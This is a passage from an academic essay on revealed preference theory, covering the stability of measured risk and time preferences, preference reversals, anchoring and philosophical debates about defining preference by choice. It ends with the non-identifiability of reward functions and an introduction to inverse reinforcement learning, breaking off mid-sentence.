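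These results are awkward for a method that treats choices as better evidence than what people say. An analyst who infers someone's attitude to risk from one session of lottery choices will often get a different answer a year later, and neither answer will predict much about how the person drives or drinks. A high score for consistency within a session, such as on the CCEI, doesn't show that preferences are stable over time, because someone can satisfy GARP perfectly in both sessions with a different utility function each time.

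But reports of smoking and drinking are also reports of choices, and some of them are very stable. Reliability was 0.91 for measures of smoking and 0.18 for measures of unethical behaviour. Records of what people repeatedly do may therefore be a better basis for revealed preference than short laboratory tasks. However, these records also reflect addiction and opportunity. For example, someone who likes risk but has no car can't drive recklessly.

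Self-ratings can be reliable without being accurate, since a person can have a settled but mistaken view of how daring they are. Some choice tasks are also much more reliable than the average. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) tested two tasks that measure discount rates and attitudes to risk, and found high reliability and "remarkably stable" individual characteristics.

### Stable averages and unstable individuals

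A group's average can stay the same while its members' values change. If Iris's value for the ticket falls from $18 to $14 and her neighbour's rises from $14 to $18, their average is $16 both times. Errors also tend to cancel out in a large group. If the error in each answer has a standard deviation of $3, the average error across 900 people has a standard deviation of only 10 cents. A stable average is therefore good evidence against a shift that affects everyone, but little evidence that any one person's values are stable.

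Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, measured the stability of both group and individual choices at a free tax-filing service in Boston. In 2007 and again in 2008, clients made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount sooner, and one in ten received the money they had chosen in one of those decisions. The group's overall pattern of choices was almost identical in the two years. For the 203 people who took part in both years and answered consistently within each list of choices, the correlation between the years was about 0.5.

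Meier and Sprenger consider this correlation high, partly because the random error they estimated in the choices would produce a lower one even if preferences were stable. For half of the returning participants, the monthly discount factors measured in the two years differed by no more than 0.025. That is a wide margin, since lowering the monthly factor from 1 to 0.975 raises the annual discount rate from zero to about 35%. Changes in income, employment and family didn't predict whose answers would change, which suggests that much of the movement was error.

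Social preferences follow a similar pattern. In *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2026) used a large representative Dutch panel to repeat an experiment they had published in 2023. Participants divided uncertain gains and losses in health or money between two anonymous people, which let the researchers separate risk aversion from inequality aversion. Most of the group results replicated. Inequality aversion was again common, and risk aversion was again weaker for losses than for gains. But the correlations between individuals' answers in the two waves were "positive but modest", and how often people repeated the same choice depended on the topic and the framing.

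Over longer periods, a person's choices in experiments can show little stability. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Participants' answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but experimental measures of risk, time and social preferences were not. For risk aversion, the correlation between experiments in different years was close to zero. People's tastes may have changed over that time, but the contrast between the survey and experimental measures of social preferences suggests that the experiments themselves caused some of the instability.

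In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) studied whether people's risk and time preferences change from day to day. They surveyed people in the Netherlands every day from 2 to 31 March 2020, as the country entered its first COVID-19 lockdown, and again from 7 to 29 December. Participants divided a budget of €10,000 between earlier and later dates up to six years apart. Goossens and Knoef used these choices to estimate each person's risk aversion, present bias and long-term discount rate.

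| Median estimate | March 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (0 = neutral) | 1.687 | 1.688 |
| Present bias, *β* (1 = none) | 0.968 | 0.947 |
| Annual discount rate | 2.3% | 2.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so comparing only the two months would have suggested that preferences were stable. But the daily estimates showed that participants were more risk averse, less present-biased and more patient on days when COVID-19 hospitalisations grew faster. An increase of 73 percentage points in the growth rate was associated with a fall in the median discount rate from 2.3% to 0.8%. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience did not vary in this way, which Goossens and Knoef attribute to the questions being too coarse.

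Goossens and Knoef describe this as change within the same 2,266 individuals. However, they list 2,020 people in March and 246 of the same people again in December, so 2,266 appears to be the number of measurements. Most participants answered on only one day, so comparing one day with another mainly means comparing different people. They controlled for age, sex, education and income, but people who fill in a survey on a day of alarming news may differ in other ways from those who do so on a calmer one. The effect was also small compared with the differences between people. Half of the participants had discount rates between −4.8% and 9.7%, a range almost ten times as wide as the 1.5-point fall.

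The pandemic also had opposite effects on different measures of risk preference. *On the Stability of Risk Preferences* compared the answers of the same students in four countries before and during it. The students rated themselves as less willing to take risks than before, but took more risk in a lottery task with real payments. An analyst who had only one of these measures would have reached the opposite conclusion from an analyst who had only the other.

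### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If preferences are stable and a researcher measures them well, people should rank two options the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Researchers call this *procedural invariance*. Suppose Iris can have a 90% chance of $10 or a 15% chance of $60, which both pay $9 on average. She chooses the safer bet, but when asked to price each one, she says $8 for the safer bet and $11 for the riskier one.

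This is a *preference reversal*. If she acts on all her answers, a trader can sell her the long shot for $11, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $8. She ends up with neither bet and $3 less than she started with. No utility function fits her answers, because she chose the safer bet over the long shot but priced it lower.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such reversals in 1971. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. They also found the pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experimental methods caused the reversals, and in 1979 they published an experiment designed to rule out explanations such as weak incentives and confusion. Reversals were at least as common when participants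 played for real money.

A popular explanation is that the form of the question directs people's attention. When Iris has to answer in dollars, the $60 prize stands out, and she sets a price too close to it. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They concluded that most reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth from intransitive preferences. This suggests that the choices were often consistent when the stated prices were not, but it doesn't show that choices are free of similar distortions.

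Most later experiments have found a difference in the same direction. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, assembled 323 experiments, 314 of which came from studies covered by a recent meta-analysis of preference reversals. In 72% of them, a larger share of people preferred the safer option when they chose than when they gave valuations. The other nine experiments compared a single choice with the same choice in a *price list*, a series of choices in which one amount changes from row to row. People usually looked less cautious in the price list, even though the change in presentation was small.

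Some psychologists conclude that people have no stable preferences and instead construct them when asked. Many economists conclude instead that one of the methods of measuring preferences is biased. Under either view, a value that an observer infers from choices alone may fail to predict the price someone will pay.

### Orderly values from an arbitrary starting point

Reversals involve contradictory answers, but a person's answers can also be perfectly consistent even when something irrelevant has set their overall level. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this *coherent arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they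 would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy.

Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all of them valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the cheaper one. The arbitrary number, or *anchor*, affected how much they offered but not how they ranked the products.

In another experiment, students listened to an unpleasant noise. Researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. All the students then said how much money they would need to hear it again. The 10-cent group wanted about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group wanted about 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises.

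The consistency tests that economists apply to purchases couldn't detect the effect of the anchors, because each student's demand would still fall as the price rose and favour better products over worse ones. The effect appears only when an analyst compares people who saw different anchors. As with the sports cards, people seem able to compare items without having much sense of what each is worth. If anchoring is strong, relative values are safer to infer than the amounts of money that cost-benefit analyses add up.

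Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In 2010 Oscar Bergman and colleagues again found that anchors affected Swedish students' valuations of products, though less for students who scored higher on a cognitive ability test. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects on valuations of common goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, and the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Anchors probably do affect some valuations, especially of unfamiliar things, but a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard seems unusual.

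### When noise can look like a reversal

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that even if preferences are stable, the share of people who appear to prefer the safer option can differ between two methods if one is noisier than the other. Random errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Suppose the ticket is always worth $20 to Iris, but her answers are normally distributed around that figure, with a standard deviation of $10 when she chooses and $5 when she states a value. The table gives the probability that she appears to prefer a sure amount to the ticket.

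| Sure amount | By choice | By stated value |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 31% | 16% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% |
| $25 | 69% | 84% |

Suppose a lottery ticket is worth somewhere between $15 and $25 to a woman, and her answers are noisier when she chooses between the ticket and cash than when she states the ticket's value. Noisier answers are closer to a coin toss, so they pull the percentage of answers favouring the ticket towards 50%. As a result, she looks more cautious when she chooses if the cash offer is $15, but more cautious when she states a value if it is $25, although her preference is the same throughout. The two methods agree only if the researcher happens to offer exactly what the ticket is worth to her.

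If errors are symmetric, both of a person's probabilities must still be on the same side of 50%, so they can differ by at most 50 points. The same limit applies to the averages for a group. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived narrower limits by adding assumptions about how preferences and errors vary between people. They then applied these tests to the 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more from two recent studies in which the same participants made choices and gave valuations. The table shows how many experiments reject stable preferences under each set of assumptions.

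| Assumptions | Stable preferences imply | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods are equally noisy | Equal shares | 67% | 55% |
| Errors and preferences are symmetric and unrelated | Both shares on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | A gap of at most 50 points, and less for most shares | 9% | 0.5% |
| Errors are symmetric | A gap of at most 50 points | 3% | 0% |

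Most of the evidence for reversals is compatible with stable preferences and ordinary noise. But it is also compatible with a good deal of instability, because these tests are weak. Even the requirement that both shares fall on the same side of 50% is met by half of all possible pairs of shares. Passing is therefore only weak evidence of stability, as it is when GARP is tested on budgets that barely cross.

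A stricter test compares each person's choices with their own valuations. Suppose people value a ticket at $20 on average and Iris says $14. Part of the difference is probably error, so her true value likely lies between the two, and she should usually choose the ticket over $14. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 1,748 such choices, where the amount on offer was below the group's average valuation but close to the participant's own. Participants took the money, the safer option, 55% of the time, while stable preferences predict less than half.

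The researchers also fitted a model in which preferences and errors are normally distributed. They divided the recent experiments into 84 sets, each built around a single valuation task. Average preferences differed significantly between choices and valuations in 77% or 82% of the sets, depending on the estimation method. Choices implied more risk aversion in about half of the sets, and valuations did in the other half. Choices tended to imply more risk aversion when the alternative to a sure amount was a lottery with two outcomes, and valuations when the lottery had three.

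This is fairly good evidence that the form of the question matters, and that the traditional claim about its direction is too simple. But the evidence depends on the assumption that valuations are normally distributed. In the recent experiments, the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean, so the answers weren't symmetric, and some of the rejections may reflect that asymmetry instead of unstable preferences.

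The standard deviation of choices was also about twice that of valuations. If preferences were the same in both, the choices must have contained much more error, so a single choice would be a worse guide to what someone wants than a single stated value. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both from the same people. They don't favor valuations for being less variable, because how a researcher asks for an answer can still bias it, even if the answer is precise.

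## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

Jo sees a cloudy sky and leaves her umbrella at home. Suppose her values never change and always add up. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 unit, and she takes it only if her expected loss from getting wet, which is the loss multiplied by the probability of rain, is greater than 1. If she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, a loss of 5 fits her choice, because the expected loss is only 0.5. If she thinks the chance is 50%, a loss of 5 doesn't fit, but a loss of 1.5 does, because the expected loss is 0.75. An observer who sees her leave without the umbrella can't tell how much she minds getting wet.

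More choices of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they only put bounds on the loss multiplied by the probability of rain. Suppose carrying a folding umbrella has a disutility of 0.6 for Jo, and carrying a tiny one has a disutility of 0.4. If she also leaves the folding umbrella behind but takes the tiny one, her expected loss must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss itself is then between 4 and 6 if she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, but between 0.8 and 1.2 if she thinks it is 50%.

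Bets can sometimes separate preferences from beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that if someone's preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility, an observer can in principle work out both their utilities and their beliefs from their choices among lotteries. For example, if Jo would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, she seems to think the chance of rain is 10%.

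This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose it is worth twice as much when it rains, because she needs a taxi. At a 10% chance of rain, the ticket is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to her, and each dollar she spends on tickets is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. She would therefore pay up to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18 cents, for the ticket. If her expected loss from getting wet is 0.5, the observer would conclude that she thinks the chance of rain is 18% and that her loss from getting wet is 2.75, when the true figures are 10% and 5.

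### Hausman's case against defining preference by choice

Hausman accepts that choices are evidence of preferences but denies that they can define them. He rejects the view that someone prefers *x* to *y* if and only if they sometimes choose *x* when *y* is available and never choose *y* when *x* is available. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She has only drunk a potion that imitates death, so he could have eloped with her. Defining preference by choice implies that Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet.

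Some economists instead define preference by what a person would choose if they had the option. Hausman replies that nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, so this definition gives up the theory's main attraction. It also still depends on the person's beliefs. Suppose King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out. We couldn't predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

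Economists also need to know how a person ranks outcomes that the person can't choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth, but not whether she accepts. To predict whether he will propose, a game theorist has to know how he ranks being accepted, being refused and not asking, as well as what he expects her to say.

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives a similar example about welfare. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. Both like it best if they both choose *a*, second best if they both choose *b*, and least if their choices differ. If both are choosing *b*, neither gains by switching alone, and no choice that either can make alone reveals that they would both be better off if they both chose *a*.

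Beliefs also affect the money values that analysts infer. Hausman mentions a 2011 study by Henderson and colleagues, which calculated what Kenyans would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea based on what they would pay to protect their water sources. Suppose a family would pay at most $10 a year for cleaner water. Avoiding a case of diarrhoea is worth $10 to the parents if they think the cleaner water prevents one case a year, but $40 if they think it prevents one every four years.

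### The case for treating preferences as patterns in choice

Many economists are not persuaded by the Romeo example, because they use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in what someone chooses. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) calls this view behaviourism and distinguishes it from the research programme that runs from Samuelson to Afriat. An economist can use Afriat's theorem and still think that preferences are mental. A behaviourist can also use "preference" to mean a state of mind in everyday conversation, as long as she doesn't use it that way in her models.

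Behaviourism is attractive because it doesn't require economists to know how people make decisions. One shopper may compare prices carefully while another buys out of habit, but if their purchases satisfy GARP, the same theory covers both. The theory would still apply if psychologists were wrong about how either shopper decides.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) responds to the argument from belief. Thoma accepts that economists have to take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, but argues that preference itself can still be a pattern in behaviour. In an example that Beck takes from her work, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If we describe the option as "eating what looks like avocado", her choice no longer suggests that she likes wasabi. Described in the same way, Romeo's choice was between poison and what he took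 to be life without Juliet.

Hausman replies that we then can't even observe the choice without knowing what the person believes. This seems right, so both sides need the same extra evidence about Jo. A behaviourist who describes her option as "going out without an umbrella when rain seems unlikely" has to find out how likely rain seemed to her.

A second objection is that if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it can't explain those choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation can work by showing that many separate facts fit one pattern, even if it doesn't name a cause. On this view, a ranking that accounts for a hundred of someone's purchases explains each one by showing how it fits with the rest.

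Behaviourists also argue that treating preferences as mental states is worse. Beck discusses Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist has to treat "coffee before a meeting" and "coffee on an ordinary day" as different options. Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed comparisons in their minds, so she concludes that the preferences in economic models aren't mental states. Beck replies that a preference could be whatever state plays the right role in causing choices, however the brain produces it. Economists could then ignore the details of psychology, just as behaviourism lets them do.

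The difference matters most when people learn something new. Hausman notes that shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Investors presumably still wanted higher returns as much as before, but their beliefs about prisons had changed. A list of their past trades wouldn't have been enough to predict this. A behaviourist could reply that utilities and probabilities together summarise a pattern in how investors trade, as they might for Jo's bets. But a summary that separates what people want from what they expect is already close to Hausman's view.

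### Declining the last apple

Some choices look inconsistent even when the person knows all the relevant facts. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who would like an apple. If one apple is left in the bowl, he politely takes nothing, but if there are two, he takes one. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because he chooses taking nothing over an apple when it is the only one left, but chooses the same apple over taking nothing when there is a second.

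In another of Sen's cases, the menu changes what the person believes. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same in both cases, but the person learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

The standard reply is that the observer has described the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is rude but taking one of two isn't, so these are different options, and Kai can consistently rank "an apple, with one left for others" above "nothing" and "nothing" above "the last apple". This explains his behavior well, and an observer can test it by checking whether he takes the last apple when he is alone, as it predicts.

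But as with the Allais choices, an analyst can make any choices consistent by describing the options more finely. For example, the person's choices among 3 apples, 2 pears and 5 plums no longer form a circle if "3 apples when the alternative is 2 pears" and "3 apples when the alternative is 5 plums" count as different options. If the analyst labels every option with its menu and the date, no option ever appears twice, so no choice can contradict another or help to predict it.

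To prevent this, Hausman borrows the philosopher John Broome's rule that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness gives Kai a reason to care whether an apple is the last one, while it is hard to see why anyone should care whether the 3 apples they are eating were chosen over pears or over plums. But applying the rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, which we can't infer from choices. Someone who thinks table manners are silly could apply the same rule and conclude that Kai is inconsistent.

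### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of planning

Suppose an observer knows exactly what someone believes and how they see their options, but the person may still make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether the observer could work out what the person wants. They divided behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it, and a *planner* turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

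Even if an observer already knew what a person would do in every situation, so that collecting more data couldn't help, every reward function would be consistent with that behaviour when paired with some planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

The table shows three pairs that fit anyone, including the person who chose apples over pears on Monday and pears over apples on Tuesday.

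| Planner | Reward for whatever the person chooses | Reward for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Fully anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | 0 | 0 |

The rational planner picks the apples on Monday because they have a reward of 1 and the pears have 0. The anti-rational planner picks them because they have a reward of −1, the lowest available. The first pair of planner and reward function implies that the person always gets what they want, and the second implies that they always get what they want least.

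Rubinstein and Salant described someone who always chooses whatever makes them least happy, perhaps because they follow a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices are consistent and would pass any test based on GARP, but an economist who inferred a ranking from them would list the options in reverse order.

More sensible accounts can be reversed in the same way. If Jo wants to stay dry and plans well except that she underestimates the chance of rain, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to get wet, underestimates the chance of rain just as much, and plans against her own goals. In general, if a planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her behaviour, so do −*R* and a planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do, because the two minus signs cancel.

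Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits can reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than that behaviour. The pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to give each chosen action a reward of 1. Reversing a sensible pair also adds very little to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Jo wants to be dry or wet.

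Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the pairs in the table. It has to specify every bias and its strength, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts what someone will pay for wine and for chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about which of the Allais choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simpler accounts would favour the wrong ones.

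Some machines are meant to learn people's goals by watching them and then act on those goals. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever such a machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour it has observed.

### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

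The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of Jo is a single character, making it the simplest account, but they would have to know the correct account first. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as finding the largest number or reversing a sign are short. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

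Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. A penalty for slow programs leaves the indifferent planner near the minimum, because it takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in the rest.

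People regularly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One example would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational planner. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner would misreport its goals too.

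An observer might instead look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she calls. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he would probably win. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which process in her brain represents her chance of winning, which requires further assumptions.

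The result shows that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to tell us what people want, though further assumptions could still make this possible. Standard revealed preference theory avoids the problem by assuming that people are fully rational, which is a strong normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a weaker one will be enough. They mention work on a method that starts by assuming people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

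### Modelling how people choose

Rubinstein and Salant suggest replacing full rationality with a specific procedure. Suppose Lena is booking a hotel, and the Bristol has more stars than the Crown and costs less.

| Hotels on offer | Lena's choice |
|---|---|
| Atlas, Bristol | Atlas |
| Bristol, Crown | Bristol |
| Atlas, Crown | Crown |
| All three | Atlas |

Lena's choices between pairs form a circle, so no single ranking fits them, but a two-step procedure does. She first crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then picks her favourite from those left. When all three hotels are on offer, she crosses out the Crown because the Bristol beats it on both, then chooses the Atlas over the Bristol.

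An observer who knew nothing about stars or prices could infer this from her choices. Adding the Bristol to the other two hotels makes her switch from the Crown to the Atlas. If she uses the procedure, the Bristol can have this effect only by eliminating the Crown. Under the model, she will therefore never choose the Crown from a list that includes the Bristol, and a single such choice would refute the model.

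The extra assumption is that Lena uses this procedure. The Bristol's price might instead have convinced her that the Crown was overpriced, just as the offer of cocaine changed the guest's opinion of the host. She would make the same choices, but her preference for the Crown over the Atlas would rest on a belief that she gives up when she sees the Bristol.

Rubinstein and Salant also want economists to record more than the options and the choice, such as the order in which the options appeared. Suppose a manager with two job applications in alphabetical order picks candidate A. She may think A is better, or she may just take whichever file is on top. Reversing the pile would help show which. Some people take the first option that is good enough, and an observer who ignores the order would think they were indifferent between all the acceptable options.

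### Ranking only what choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without a theory of how people choose. Roughly, their rule ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Lena never chooses the Bristol when she could have the Atlas, and never chooses the Crown when she could have the Bristol. The rule therefore ranks the Atlas above the Bristol and the Bristol above the Crown. It doesn't rank the Atlas against the Crown, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

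This relation isn't transitive, but under weak assumptions it has no cycles, so every menu contains at least one option that no other option beats. It also never ranks a rejected option above the one chosen from the same menu. If Lena picks a hotel from a list, no other hotel on that list can rank above it. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that this approach avoids relying on claims, perhaps impossible to verify, about people's underlying objectives.

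The rule can still count a mistake as a preference. If Sam always mistakes wasabi for avocado and so always chooses it over bread, the rule ranks wasabi above bread. An analyst could leave out choices based on false beliefs, but would need to know what Sam believed. If enough of a person's choices conflict, the rule ranks almost none of the options.

Chambers and Hayashi (2008) make this last criticism in *Choice and individual welfare* and propose a rule that always gives a ranking. Suppose you are buying a gift for a friend who chooses *x* when only *x* and *y* are available, but *y* when *z* is also available. The rule gives each choice in each situation a weight. To score an option, you multiply the share of the time the person chooses it in each situation by its weight there, then add up the results. If your friend's choice from two options has a weight of 2 and the choice from three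 has a weight of 1, *x* scores 2 and *y* scores 1, so you should buy *x*, but if the weights are reversed, you should buy *y*.

Chambers and Hayashi derive this sum mainly from the requirement that if someone's weekday choices and weekend choices each support *x* over *y*, all the choices together must too. But the analyst has to decide in advance how much each situation counts. They accept this because they think choices alone can't distinguish someone who makes mistakes from someone who has no consistent preference.

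### Predicting choices under other information

We can also test an account of what someone wants by checking what it predicts they would do if they had different information. If getting wet is a loss of 5 for Jo, she should take her umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 20%. If it is a loss of 1.5, she should take it only above about 67%. If she hears a forecast of a 40% chance of rain and then takes the umbrella, the loss of 1.5 no longer fits.

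This test assumes that Jo believes the forecast and that hearing it doesn't change how much she minds the rain. The first assumption can fail if she has often seen forecasts turn out wrong. The second is harder to defend when the information comes from someone who wants to influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss advertisements that manipulate people into buying a product. The advertiser may have made these people want the product, or may have taken over their behaviour without changing what they want, and the purchases are consistent with both. An analyst who uses choices made after new information has to decide which kinds of influence count as informing someone.

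Predictions about small changes in information are also easier to check than claims about what people would want if they knew everything. We can tell Jo the forecast and watch what she does, but we can't tell her every consequence of getting wet.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed that the observer knows what the person would do under every forecast, so even a complete set of such predictions doesn't solve their problem. If Jo takes her umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is 40%, she may want to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and always act against her own goals.

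## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what an agent values from a sequence of actions, where each action determines which ones are possible next. The turns someone takes while cycling to work form such a sequence, whereas a shopper's basket is a single choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes revealed preference theory as similar in spirit, although economists have rarely used the newer method.

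The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as Maya's position on the map as she cycles to work. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for each state. A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number. *Discounting* works as it does in discounted utility, with the discount factor written *γ*. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the value of its policy is the expected sum

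V = E[R(*s*₀) + *γ*R(*s*₁) + *γ*²R(*s*₂) + …].

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. As AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, the observer typically assumes that the policy is stable over time and that the agent derived it from some reward function. Defining value as a discounted sum of rewards also assumes that value is additive over time.

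### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks such as driving by watching an expert. Drivers trade off speed, distance from other cars and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but doubted that they could write down the right weights. They assumed that the reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features:

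R(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + …

Each *φ* measures one feature of the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. Because the weights never change, we can take them outside the sum over time. The value of a policy *π* is then

V(*π*) = *w*₁*μ*₁(*π*) + *w*₂*μ*₂(*π*) + …,

where *μ*₁(*π*) is the expected discounted total of the first feature. If *γ* is 0.9 and Maya's first three steps are all in a park, her total for parks so far is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A whole journey becomes a basket that contains an amount of each feature.

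Suppose Maya's usual route has totals of 4 for parks and 1 for busy junctions, and she could have taken a direct route with totals of 2 and 0. If she maximises value, then 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*w*₁, so 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0, where *w*₁ is her weight on parks and *w*₂ is her weight on junctions. This doesn't show that she likes parks, because weights of −1 on parks and 3 on junctions would also fit. If she could also have taken a main road with totals of 1 and 4, then *w*₁ must be at least as large as *w*₂. Together, the two inequalities imply that her weight on parks isn't negative, but her weight on junctions could have either sign.

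Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, such as the direct route. It finds the weights of a fixed overall size that make Maya's route beat that policy by the largest margin. Here the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, because her totals are higher than the direct route's by 2 and 1. The algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare, and repeats until no weights make Maya's route beat every policy on the list by more than a small tolerance. Here it stops almost at once, because her route is the best of the three under those weights.

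Suppose Maya's true weights are 1 and −1, so she dislikes junctions.

| Route | Parks | Junctions | Value with true weights (1, −1) | Value with inferred weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4 | 1 | **3** | **9** |
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Main road | 1 | 4 | −3 | 6 |
| New path, opened later | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function. They guarantee only that the learned policy performs almost as well as the expert's. This holds because the two policies have nearly the same feature totals, and so nearly the same value under any weights of limited size. If the true reward also depends on something the features leave out, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward missing in any state.

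That is enough for a machine that only has to copy Maya on the same streets. But when the new path opens, she will switch to it, even though the inferred weights predict that she won't. Economists face the same problem when they try to predict what a new tax would do. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effects depend on investors' preferences for trading and not just on how they trade now.

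### Reward functions that fit equally well

A reward function that gives every state 0 fits anything Maya could do, just as a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any record of purchases.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises all the reward functions that fit a given policy. Suppose we call whatever action the agent takes in each state *a*₁. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a list of rewards **R**, one for each state. The agent's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*,

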